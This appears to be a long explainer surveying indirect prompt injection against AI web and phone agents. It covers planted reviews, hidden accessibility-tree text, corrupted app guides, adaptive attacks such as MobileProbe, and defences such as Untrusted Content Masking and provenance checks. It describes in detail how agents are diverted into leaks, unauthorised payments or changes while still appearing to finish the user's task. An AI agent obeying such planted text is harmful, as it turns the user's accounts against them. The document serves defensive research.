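# Defending AI agents against indirect prompt injection through attacker-writable regions, meaning checks and grounded actions

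## How other people's text reaches an agent and takes over its actions

A web agent is a program that uses a large language model to operate a browser on someone's behalf. The user types a request, such as an order for headphones, and the program opens pages, fills in forms and presses buttons until the order has gone through. Phone agents do the same with apps. These programs work inside the user's logged-in accounts, with access to the saved card and address, and they process whatever is on the screen. Strangers supply much of that content, including reviews, comments, private messages and advertisements.

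In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into content that the agent will read while it works, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system's own input box. One family of defences focuses on the application around the model. Some mark the regions that outsiders can write to, some check text and actions against the user's request, and some tie each action to a target that the system set from trusted information.

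### The loop

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that browser agents follow. The software around the model captures the current page and adds it to the model's context, the running text that already holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the record of earlier steps. The model then writes one action, and the software executes it in the browser and captures the page again. This repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user. Each capture can add other people's text to the context, where it sits beside the user's request and can affect the next action and later ones.

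An agent observes a page in one of a few forms. If it works from a screenshot, it clicks at pixel coordinates. The Document Object Model (DOM) is the complete tree of elements from which the browser builds the page. It is long and full of material that never appears on the screen. Many agents instead get the accessibility tree, a simplified text description of the interface that browsers produce for screen readers. Each button is on one line with its name and a short reference such as "e12", which the agent uses to press it.

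### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program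 that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own.

Developers wrap each piece of text in a label for its role (system, user, tool output and so on) and train the model to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how those labels affect the model internally. They wrapped each of a set of ordinary web passages in every label in turn, then trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. When the researchers ran the classifiers on a real conversation, they found that the style of the text overrode its label. Passages in the style of the model's own private reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, both before and after the researchers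 relabelled the entire conversation as user text.

That detailed analysis covers a single open model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they measured the most. An agent can therefore treat a product review written like a user's request partly as a user's request, however the developer has labelled it.

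### Injections on live websites

People have been planting such text on real web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrasings, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Most were aimed at crawlers and scrapers, and were meant to make them produce junk, stop them from reusing the content, or expose them as bots.

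Who wrote the injections matters for defences built around attacker-writable regions. Site operators had placed 78.4% of them on their own sites, while 20.1% were in third-party material such as job postings and only 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions from users. Malicious reviews are therefore rare in this collection, but it includes few pages behind a login, where a shopping agent does much of its work. Around 70% of the injections were in places such as page headers and code comments, which an agent that works from screenshots would never receive.

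Two documented cases were plainly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a website that posed as documentation for a programming library and carried hidden text presenting a $3 licence payment as a routine step. Zscaler built an agent that had a payment tool with no spending limit, and tested it on the site in a sandbox with 26 different models. The agent made the payment with four of them. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reports a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed reviewer. In both cases the attacker ran the whole site, so a defence that relies on the site operator to say which parts of a page are safe would not have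 helped unless it had first excluded the site itself.

Google scanned the same public web archive for several months and found mostly unsophisticated pranks and attempts to manipulate search results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### One shop page

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular pair of headphones from an online shop. The shop supplies the product page's title, price and Buy button. Below them are customer reviews, one of which contains an attacker's instruction to change the account's delivery address before ordering. An undefended agent reads the whole page, including that review, and may well open the account settings next. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar page, where the review tries to obtain the user's credit card details.

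A defence can block text based on the region of the page it came from. The review box is attacker-writable because anyone with an account can fill it. If each element carries a trust label, which shows whether the site operator can vouch for its content, the software can replace the review with a labelled placeholder before the model sees the page. This is known as masking. It works without judging whether the wording is suspicious, but someone has to supply correct labels.

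A second way to stop the attack is to check the meaning of the text or the action. Buying headphones doesn't involve changing a delivery address, so a checker that compares each proposed step with the request could refuse that change. This can work even on a site that has no labels. But the checker is often a language model too, and if it has to read the review, the attacker has a chance to persuade it as well.

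Before acting in the browser, the system has to turn an intention such as "click Buy" into a command on one particular element, a step called action grounding. If the system uses only trusted information to decide that the command must go to the shop's own Buy button for this product, text in a review cannot redirect it to another button. This makes the system less flexible, since pages change and the right button is not always where the system expected it.

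### What a click means

Agents would be easier to defend if they acted through dedicated tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a tool for sending email, which takes a recipient, a subject and a body, with a command to click at a point on the screen. The effect of the email tool is known in advance, so a developer can write a rule for it, such as allowing emails only to people in the address book. The click might log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. On the shop page that Villa and colleagues describe, the same click command could complete the purchase, reply to the attacker's review or open an advertisement.

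Inspecting the command more closely does not show what a click will do. Zverev and colleagues point out that the page's scripts and the shop's servers determine the effect, which the software running the agent cannot predict in general. The web address is also a poor guide, because one shop serves its own prices, its customers' reviews and the user's private account details from the same address, and the shop's operator is the one who knows which is which.

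A useful rule about clicks therefore needs application semantics, meaning facts about what the parts of the application are and do, such as which button places an order and which box holds customers' text. Some published defences ask the site operator to annotate the page or write a map of the site's functions, while Prismata has a model infer these facts from the page's structure. A defence can be no better than the facts it relies on, and an attacker who can corrupt them doesn't need to fool the agent.

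### One model that plans and one that reads

Many later designs borrow from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), a blog post about email assistants. Willison splits the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

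To summarise the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the message under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and returns only a confirmation that it exists. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to the user. The privileged model, which has access to the tools, never receives the sender's text. Willison allows one exception, in which the privileged model may see answers that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. Later systems extended this exception to other type-restricted answers.

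Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it was complex and gave users a worse experience. But he thought the usual alternative, asking the user to approve each risky action, would also fail, because people learn to click OK as fast as they can.

The pattern stops control-flow attacks but not data-flow attacks. A control-flow attack changes which actions the agent takes, as when the review sends the agent to the account settings. The split between the two models stops this because nothing in the review reaches the planner. A data-flow attack leaves the planned actions unchanged but feeds them false values. For example, if the user had asked for the best-reviewed headphones under £80, the planner would call the quarantined model to get the product's name. A planted review could make that model return the attacker's product, and the agent would then follow the plan exactly and buy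 the wrong thing.

Better models alone would not remove this second problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an agent that never follows outside instructions can still pass an attacker's data into its tools. The usual remedy is information-flow control, which labels data by where it came from and, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains, uses those labels to block it at sensitive points. It is debatable how much of the problem is the agent designer's responsibility. Villa and colleagues treat fake reviews that merely favour one product as out of scope, because shops had to moderate them long before agents existed.

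A more basic difficulty for web agents is that the planner normally needs to see the page to know what to do next. Foerster and colleagues had a planner write its whole plan before looking at anything. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents use dedicated tools, plans averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. On ordinary computer tasks, their system's plans averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, because the planner had to allow for every cookie notice and login page that might appear.

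### Measuring a defence

The tests often measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and the task success rate, which is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes. Neither means much alone, since an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

Khodayari and colleagues ran into a version of this when they had 13 models summarise pages containing injections. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in only 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. That looks like a large gain in safety, until one sees that 25.8% of the raw-response runs ended in an error because the input was too long for the model. (The worst result for any size of model was 8%, for small models on plain text. These models had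 only to write a summary, so the figures say little about agents that can act.)

Many evaluations test a defence against a fixed set of attacks designed without that defence in mind. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, have defeated many defences that rely on a model's judgement. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that they bypassed 12 recent defences, most with a success rate above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

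To avoid guessing how clever the attacker is, Zverev and colleagues test against a worst-case adversary who chooses the output of any model that has read untrusted content. In the shop example, the attacker would dictate the next action of any agent that had seen the review, and the answer of any checker that had read it. Real attackers seldom have that much control, but the assumption takes the model's own resistance out of the result, so any remaining protection comes from the software around it.

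## What the MIRAGE tests on phone screens ruled out and left open

A defence for phones often has less information to use than one for web pages. Most phone agents view the device mainly through screenshots, according to *PriMobiBench* (2026), and only some also receive the accessibility tree. An agent that gets only pixels receives a customer's review and the shop's Buy button in one image, with nothing in the data to mark where the shop's content ends and the customer's begins.

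Even if software can't label the parts of a picture, it can look for signs that something in it is fake. In *MIRAGE* (May 2026), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested this idea after measuring how often planted text diverts a phone agent.

### Eleven aims on ten apps

The attacker in these tests could write only what any user of an app can write, such as a review, comment, message or profile, and could not change the app, the agent or the phone's operating system. Guo and colleagues made 1,111 test images by using AI models to edit planted text into 96 ordinary screenshots from ten popular apps, including Amazon, WhatsApp, TikTok and Spotify. Each image came with a harmless request from the user and one action that the attacker wanted instead. The agent looked at the image once and chose a single action, such as a tap, a swipe or a wait. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the attacker's action.

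All five models were vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time against GPT-4o mini and 23.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B, with GLM-4.5V and two smaller Qwen models in between. Success depended far more on the attacker's aim than on the model. Averaged over the models, text meant to make the agent wait worked 72% of the time, while text meant to make it go back a page worked 8%. Guo and colleagues think the models tend to comply with anything that reads like ordinary procedural guidance, as a request to wait does.

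The average success rate of about 27% combines attacks with different aims. An agent that waits wastes a little time, but one that opens an attacker's link or grants a permission may do real damage. Without the waiting attacks, the average would drop to about 22%. Attacks aimed at opening a link succeeded 40% of the time, and those aimed at getting a permission granted succeeded 20% of the time.

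### Why filtering by appearance failed

Guo and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting filters that judge whether a screen looks genuine. One is that realism did not predict whether an attack succeeded. They had a language model score the realism of 200 of their images and compared the scores with the share of agents that each image fooled. The rank correlation was -0.03 on a scale from -1 to 1. A filter with a stricter realism threshold would therefore remove effective and ineffective attacks alike.

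This result is weaker than it looks. Realism is hard to score. Three human raters agreed only slightly on a similar set of images, and the language model's scores matched theirs only loosely. Such noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The researchers had also discarded the worst-looking images, so the finding applies only among fairly convincing ones. A filter that caught 95% of attacks would be well worth having even if the rest were just as effective as the ones it caught.

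MIRAGE's other, more direct reason comes from a test in which Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model, was shown each screenshot and asked whether it was an authentic, unmodified app screen. The model flagged 58.7% of the attacks, but also 36.5% of the clean screens (35 out of 96). Counting only its most confident verdicts barely helped, since it then flagged 47.2% of the attacks and still flagged 33.3% of the clean screens.

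*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Android test tasks in MobileWorld take 27.8 steps on average. At those rates, a classifier that checked the screen at every step would raise about ten false alarms in an average task. Even a five-screen task would finish without a false alarm only about 10% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. Attacks are also likely to be rare. If one screen in a thousand carried an injection, then over a million screens the classifier would catch 587 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 365,000 false alarms, or roughly 620 for every attack it caught. Stopping the agent at each alarm would make it useless, and asking the user about each one would invite the habit of clicking OK that Willison warned about.

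The burden would fall unevenly. The classifier flagged 70% of clean Spotify screens and no clean Amazon screens, although there were at most ten clean screens per app. Nor did it concentrate on the attacks that worked best:

| Attacker's aim | Average success across five models | Share of attack images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent wait | 72% | 70% |
| Make it give an answer | 42% | 72% |
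| Make it open an outside link | 40% | 46% |
| Make it end the task early | 26% | 78% |
| Make it type into a field | 19% | 30% |
| Make it follow an account | 17% | 41% |
| Make it go back | 8% | 72% |

The test may even overstate how well the classifier would work on a real phone. Guo and colleagues told it to look for traces of editing, such as mismatched fonts, colours and alignment, and their images were edited pictures that could contain such traces. On a real phone, the app would draw the attacker's review in the same font as every other review. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher rates in the table to wording that reads like an instruction and seems out of place, so the classifier was probably judging the text as well as its appearance.

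Detectors built to look for malicious instructions do better than this. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes a trained detector for screenshots of whole web pages. It falsely flagged 6.1% of clean pages and had an F1 score of 93.3 out of 100, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best general-purpose model in the same test scored 78.7 and falsely flagged 28.1% of clean pages. *SnapGuard* (2026), which presents another screenshot detector, fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% to avoid disrupting the agent. At that rate, a detector that checked every step would still interrupt an average MobileWorld task once or twice.

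How well these detectors work still depends on how conspicuous the attack is. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) asked a larger Qwen model to find injections in screenshots of shopping and booking apps. The model raised no false alarms and caught at least 97% of the two most blatant kinds of attack, but only 18% and 21% of the two subtlest. *WAInjectBench* (2025) reports a similar contrast on web pages. Image detectors did well on pop-ups, which change the layout, but the best text detectors beat them on explicit instructions that matched the surrounding page.

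Altering the screenshots before the agent sees them is no more dependable. When Hu and colleagues added visual noise, attack success fell from 52.2% to 41.3% in one setting and rose from 45.8% to 60.0% in another. The noise also made it harder for the agent to read the prices and ratings it was supposed to compare.

The MIRAGE results rule out relying on a small model, not trained for the task, to judge whether a screen looks real. They leave open whether other pixel-based detectors could work, though a trained one would still face adaptive attacks like those of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues.

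### Whether risk follows user-written content

Guo and colleagues also argue that an app's risk rises with the share of the visible screen that its users fill. Amazon had the highest average attack success rate at 43%, followed by X at 35%, and Facebook and Temu at 30%. TikTok had the lowest at 20%, just below WhatsApp at 21%. If the claim were right, app designers could estimate their exposure mostly by measuring that share.

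But the researchers report no measurements of screen area. They sorted the apps by description into two groups, those dominated by cards of user content and those dominated by chat bubbles, short captions or media playback.

Amazon's result is the most striking but also the least certain. Only 59 of the 1,111 images came from Amazon, and they covered 7 of the 11 aims. Success depends heavily on the aim, so an app's expected rate depends on which four are missing. If the seven aims were equally common and each worked as well as it did on average elsewhere, that rate could be from about 16% to about 34%. Under these assumptions, the missing aims could explain at most 7 of the 16 points by which Amazon exceeded the overall average.

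Other details count against the claim. TikTok and Instagram supplied many test images because their photos and videos offered more places for planted text, yet TikTok had the lowest success rate. WhatsApp chats consist almost entirely of text that people have typed, yet WhatsApp had the second-lowest. A proper test would measure the attacker-writable area on each screen and compare attacks with the same aim. Until someone does that, the safer conclusion is that success depends mostly on what the attacker wants the agent to do.

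### Three directions, none of them tested

Since visual filtering failed, Guo and colleagues conclude that a defence has to work on something else. They propose payload semantics, action grounding and the user-controllable surface as candidates, but they tested none of them.

A checker could compare what the planted text asks for (its payload semantics), or the action it leads to, with the user's request. VeriSafe Agent checks actions on phones this way. Attacks that resemble the task would be the hardest to catch. In the MIRAGE images, text that imitated ordinary rows and captions was the least likely to look suspicious, and some of it was quite effective.

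Action grounding would restrict where an action can land, which would help against attacks that redirect a tap from one button to another. It would do little against the attackers' most successful aim, because an agent that waits or gives up on the task has no target on the screen.

MIRAGE calls an app's attacker-writable regions the user-controllable surface. A defence that could locate those regions would cover every attack in the study, since the attacker could write nowhere else. On the web, software can find such regions in the DOM and mask them, but a screenshot has no DOM, so on a phone the app would have to identify them or a model would have to estimate where they are. Masking would also hide content the agent needs, because the user requests in the study all asked for something that other users had posted, such as a particular review.

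### Single steps and a missing baseline

The MIRAGE tests stop after one action, so they can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake on the next screen, or whether a wrong tap would lead to a purchase or a leak. Guo and colleagues also ran no matching tests on the unaltered screens. They worded the user's requests so that the altered region was always one of several reasonable places to tap. An agent might sometimes have tapped there without the attack, and those taps would have been counted as successful attacks.

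Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every altered screen with its clean version. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent chose the attacker's product on the altered screen and something else on the clean one. Attacks still succeeded up to 52.2% of the time on screens from commercial apps. The pairing also showed that judging an agent by whether it finishes can be misleading. In one setup, the share of runs in which the agent made any choice rose from 42.0% to 72.4% under attack, because the planted text made it choose sooner.

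The models in the MIRAGE study were small or old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers left out models built specifically to operate screens. Within the Qwen family, attack success fell from 28.9% on the 8-billion-parameter model to 23.0% on the 32-billion-parameter one, but *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives little reason to expect larger models to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues ran six agents through 142 complete tasks in real Android apps, with planted text in emails, posts, files and tool output. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro, at 66.9%, and least often against MAI-UI-8B, a small model made for operating screens, at 40.4%. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent never reached the planted text, but they caution that the small model's lower rate may still partly reflect weaker ability.

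### MobileProbe: the same agent at 7% and 85%

In November 2026, Jin and colleagues showed how much these rates depend on the attacker's effort. Their system, MobileProbe, records an agent's route through a task, plants text on a page along that route, and revises the text after each failure, for up to 15 runs per task. They tested three agents on 83 attack cases in 12 apps. One agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, another paired that model with a smaller one that locates elements on the screen, and the third ran on GUI-Owl-1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model for phones.

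Fixed attacks adapted from older benchmarks succeeded against the Gemini agent 6.8% of the time, while MobileProbe succeeded 85.1% of the time. MobileProbe's success rates against the other two agents were 86.3% and 85.1%. With only the fixed attacks, the Gemini agent would have seemed fairly safe. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026), five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never chose the attacker's target in about 50 trials each, but the same caution applies because those trials also used fixed attacks.

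MobileProbe's 85% isn't directly comparable with MIRAGE's 23% to 30%, because MobileProbe gets repeated attempts, while each MIRAGE image got one. Almost half of MobileProbe's cases also use a fake dialog box from a tampered app that the user has installed, which gives the attacker more power than a review does. On the 44 cases that use only planted text, the success rates were 78.0% to 81.8%. When these planted-text attacks aimed to disrupt, a failed task counted as a successful attack, even though the Gemini agent failed about 45% of its tasks without any attack. But this doesn't explain the high overall rate, because attacks that aimed to leak data or make unauthorised changes succeeded more often than those that aimed to disrupt.

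Jin and colleagues also found that when a human expert chose the location of the planted text in advance, agents missed it in 12.0% to 22.9% of tasks, depending on the agent. A fixed benchmark would record those runs as safe. When an attack succeeded on a task that the Gemini agent could normally complete, the agent also completed the user's task 68.1% of the time. In those cases, the user would see the expected result and have little reason to check.

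Jin and colleagues suggest two defences that they did not test. One is to compare on-screen instructions with the user's task, which is close to what Guo and colleagues mean by payload semantics. The other is to monitor for unexpected data transfers, whether or not the task succeeds.

### Agents that read the accessibility tree

Giving a phone agent the accessibility tree restores some of the structure that a screenshot lacks, but it also gives attackers another way to inject instructions. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026; "A11y" is short for "accessibility") reports 420 trials on two Android agent frameworks that rely mainly on the tree, with text planted in places such as notifications, web pages, calendar entries and contact notes. In most trials, the attacker wanted the agent to leave its task and look up the phone's build number, a harmless stand-in for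 private data.

Both the model and the software around it made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. On the framework MobileRun, attacks succeeded 82.2% of the time with the model Gemma 4 and 54.4% with Qwen3.6. On Mobile-Use, which divides the work among several specialised components, the rates were 75.0% with Gemma 4 and 15.0% with Qwen3.6. Each combination of attack, model and setting had only five trials, so a single trial moves a result by 20 points, and the overall ranking is more reliable than the result for any one combination.

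One attack put text in the accessibility tree that the app never displayed. It succeeded in 95% of MobileRun trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. Neither a user watching the screen nor a filter that examined screenshots would have detected the text. Giving the agent screenshots as well had mixed effects. With Gemma, it cut attack success from 89% to 62% when the agent planned before acting, but raised it from 85% to 90% in the simpler mode.

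The most successful attack targeted a guide that MobileRun's planner consults on how to use a particular app. After the researchers altered the guide, the attack worked in all 20 trials, with both models. An attacker could corrupt a defence in the same way if it depends on a description of the app.

Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend provenance checks. The agent would record which app and interface element each piece of text came from, and whether the user could see it. Text from web pages, notifications or contact notes could inform an answer but could not change the plan. A separate check would compare any move into another app with the original request, so that opening the phone's settings while summarising a shopping list would need approval. The researchers have not tested these recommendations on their benchmark.

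Ahn and Lee tested a simple provenance check in October 2026. They modified Android to record which apps had supplied the text that an agent had read in the previous 60 seconds. If any of those apps was untrusted, the system blocked any message the user had not confirmed. Two small models chose the attacker's recipient in all 19 recorded attack trials, but no message went out. The check also stopped all 20 harmless messages that they tried to send after the agent had read the same untrusted content. In one further trial, it held up an unrelated task that began too soon afterwards.

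Android identifies which app supplied a piece of text but not who wrote it. A malicious review and the price beside it both come from the Amazon app. If the system trusts Amazon, it accepts the review, and if it doesn't, the agent can't act after looking at any product. Ahn and Lee found a larger gap with web pages embedded in an app, where the accessibility data they inspected named the app but not the site the text came from. With a modified browser that supplied the site's address, their system could accept a passage from one site and refuse the same passage from another. The address still would not separate a shop's prices from its customers' reviews, since both come from the same site.

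## Hiding visitors' text from the agent with Untrusted Content Masking

Web pages give a defence more structure to work with than Android does. In the DOM, each review normally has its own element, separate from the price and the Buy button. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a defence, UCM, that uses this structure to hide visitors' text before the agent sees the page. If the agent needs to know something about the hidden text, it asks a second model, which answers with a Boolean (true or false), a number, a date or an item from a fixed list.

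The design relies on two observations. The structure of the DOM is usually enough to tell which parts of a page outsiders can write to, without reading what they wrote. Most tasks also don't depend on the wording of that text. For example, an agent can sort products by price without seeing any reviews.

### From label to placeholder

The site operator first adds an attribute in the page's code to each element whose content it can't vouch for, along with a short name such as "review". These elements include comments and reviews, as well as listings that the operator chose to show but collected from other sellers.

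When the page loads, a script finds the labelled elements, hides their content and displays a placeholder such as "id: review:2" instead. The operator supplies the name ("review") and the script supplies the number, so a visitor controls neither. The script also watches for elements that appear later, such as newly loaded comments, and masks them.

The agent in these tests works from screenshots. The script changes the page before the agent captures it, so the agent sees placeholders instead of reviews. It therefore doesn't have to work out from pixels who wrote which text, which was the difficulty with phone screenshots. It can still click a placeholder that serves as a link or button, so it can open a discussion without seeing its title.

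### Questions with restricted answers

When a task depends on visitors' text, the agent calls a quarantined model, as in Willison's two-model pattern. UCM normally uses answers that software can verify, which were an exception in that pattern.

The agent supplies the placeholder's identifier, a question in ordinary language, the type of answer it wants and any limits on that answer. It must give a minimum and a maximum if it wants a number, and list the options if it wants a choice from a list. The software then passes the hidden text and the question to the quarantined model, which writes a sentence or two of reasoning followed by an answer. The software discards the reasoning and forwards the answer only if it fits the requested type.

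Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) argue for such answers in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They reason that a command needs some free text, which a number can't contain. A Boolean is equivalent to a choice between 0 and 1, and an item from a fixed list is text that someone trusted has already approved. In one of their test cases, a shopping agent's quarantined model gave each review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supported the product and how relevant it was. The planner received the median of each score across the reviews.

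In that design, the developer decides in advance what the quarantined model will report. UCM lets the agent choose the question and the type of answer as it works, so developers don't have to write questions for every kind of page beforehand.

This flexibility creates a loophole, because an agent could rebuild a hidden sentence by asking for one letter at a time. UCM therefore allows at most five questions about each element per task, and at most ten options in a list. Five answers from lists of ten can distinguish only 100,000 possibilities, which is enough to mislead an agent about a fact but not to spell out an instruction. (Numbers can carry more, since the agent sets their range.)

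### The headphones again

On the shop page from the first example, the operator would label the review box but not the title, price or Buy button. The agent would see the product, its price and a column of numbered placeholders in place of the reviews. The instruction to change the delivery address would still be on the page but would never enter the agent's context. The agent could buy the headphones without asking any questions.

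Suppose the user had told the agent to buy the headphones only if most reviewers find them comfortable. For each review, the agent would ask the quarantined model, "Does this reviewer find the headphones comfortable?", and request a Boolean. Even if the malicious review took over that model completely, the model could return only true or false. The attacker could change one answer about comfort but could not mention the delivery address to the agent.

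### What the guarantee covers

UCM stops control-flow attacks by construction, so its protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted text is. The agent's context holds its own instructions and past steps, the user's request, the operator's content, the placeholders and the typed answers. Only the answers can carry anything from an attacker. Nikolić and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls the quarantined model's output. That attacker can still return only the kinds of answer the agent requested, and none of these can carry an instruction to visit a site or open a menu. UCM also blocks instructions hidden in masked images, because the agent never sees those images.

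The guarantee is a little narrower than the term "control flow" suggests. If the agent decides which comment to post by asking whether a bug report is critical, a false answer can change which comment it posts. The attacker can push the agent towards one of the options it was already considering, but can't add a new one. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* and call the remaining problem "outcome manipulation".

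The argument also holds only if the site operator is honest. A dishonest one could put an instruction in the product title and leave it unlabelled. The argument therefore doesn't cover most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, because site operators had placed them on their own sites. Nikolić and colleagues reply that visiting a malicious site is unsafe whatever the agent does, and that about 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations, receive half of all internet traffic. They suggest using UCM on a list of trusted domains and ordinary detection elsewhere. A small documentation site like the one Zscaler described would probably not be on such a list, so the agent would have weaker protection there.

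The labels must also be correct for every element that an outsider can fill. The site must have no bugs that let visitors insert working code into a page, since such code could remove the mask.

### Who supplies the labels

Nikolić and colleagues distinguish an active operator, who labels the site's pages, from a passive one, who is honest but does nothing to help. Their main experiments assume an active operator. They argue that labelling takes little work because operators already know which parts of their pages show other people's content. The researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit themselves and needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site. A CSS selector is a pattern that matches elements by features such as their tag or class name, so one selector can cover every comment on a site.

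It is unclear whether operators will do this. Nikolić and colleagues took it as a sign that they might when OpenAI asked site owners to add accessibility tags to help the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. OpenAI has since retired the browser (see its help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*).

Google's Chrome team now asks for something closer to a trust label in WebMCP, its system for letting websites offer tools directly to agents in the browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that sites consider adding a hint to any tool that returns user-generated or outside content. The hint covers only the tool's output, not the elements of an ordinary page. In companion advice for agent builders, Chrome for Developers recommends marking such output clearly for the model and telling the model not to follow commands in it. This is weaker than masking because the model still reads the text and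 may still follow an attacker's commands.

### Task success and cost

To measure how much masking hinders an agent, Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a web shop, a forum and a job board, and labelled every element. Each site had ten tasks. Five needed only the operator's content, such as filtering a shop's products by size. The other five needed content that the mask hid, such as the number of votes on a forum post about a particular bug. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each attempted the 100 tasks three times, with and without masking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the quarantined model throughout.

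Masking barely changed task success in either group. The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times that of the undefended agent. The increases were larger on tasks that required questions to the quarantined model. About 15% of tasks cost less with masking. Nikolić and colleagues think this is because the masked pages were less cluttered, which led the agent to, for example, use a filter instead of scrolling through a long list.

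The same people designed the sites, the labels and the tasks, so the test favored UCM. They also tried UCM on GitLab, a real platform for managing software projects, using manually written labels and 41 task templates from the WebArena benchmark. The agent still solved most of the tasks, but the models gave up on four templates. All four needed free text from a masked region, such as the names of a project's top contributors, and a Boolean or a number can't supply a name the agent doesn't already know.

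As a fallback for these cases, the agent may ask the quarantined model for free text once it has declared a task unsolvable. The user sees the agent's question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, and can approve, edit or reject the answer before it reaches the agent. With this option, the agent solved as many GitLab tasks as it did without any defence.

With the fallback, the guarantee no longer holds for those answers, because security depends on the user noticing malicious text. The conditions for noticing it are better than in a routine permission request, since the user can compare a short answer with its source, and the agent asks only after giving up on the other route. A name or an email address is easy to check, but a long summary would be harder, and people who approve many of them may fall into the habit that Willison described. The evaluation doesn't measure how often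 users would approve something harmful.

Nikolić and colleagues mention another option that they did not build: letting the agent see the untrusted text but then blocking it from certain actions, such as leaving the page.

Chow and colleagues ran UCM on a larger set of 154 GitLab tasks in November 2026, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 75.3% of them. Their own defence, in which a model writes a program for the whole task before opening the site, completed 92.9%, but it needs a hand-built set of trusted functions for each site. An undefended agent that used only the browser completed 64.9%, though they stopped it after 30 steps and allowed UCM 120.

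The costs in that test look very different from the original ones. UCM averaged $4.01 and 469 seconds per task, while the undefended browser agent averaged about $0.16 and 60 seconds. This gap overstates the cost of masking, because the two agents had different step limits and UCM's figures come from GitLab alone. Expensive failures also affect averages more than the medians that Nikolić and colleagues reported, and in most of their own most expensive runs the agent used up its steps without solving the task. The original range of 1.05 to 1.84 is therefore best read as the cost of a typical task on a simple, well-labelled site.

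### The WASP attacks

None of those tasks involved an attack, so Nikolić and colleagues tested security with the benchmark from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark runs on copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, and the attacker can do only what an ordinary user can, such as opening an issue (GitLab's term for a bug report or request) or posting a comment. There are 12 attacker goals on GitLab and 9 on the forum, ranging from deleting a project to harassing another user. Combining each goal with two harmless user tasks and two forms of attack gives 84 cases.

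WASP counts an attack as an intermediate success if it diverts the agent from the user's task, and as an end-to-end success if the agent finishes what the attacker wanted. With the models of early 2025, attacks diverted the agent in 17% to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security through incompetence", because agents that had started to follow the attacker often failed to complete the job. More capable agents could fail less often and so lose this protection.

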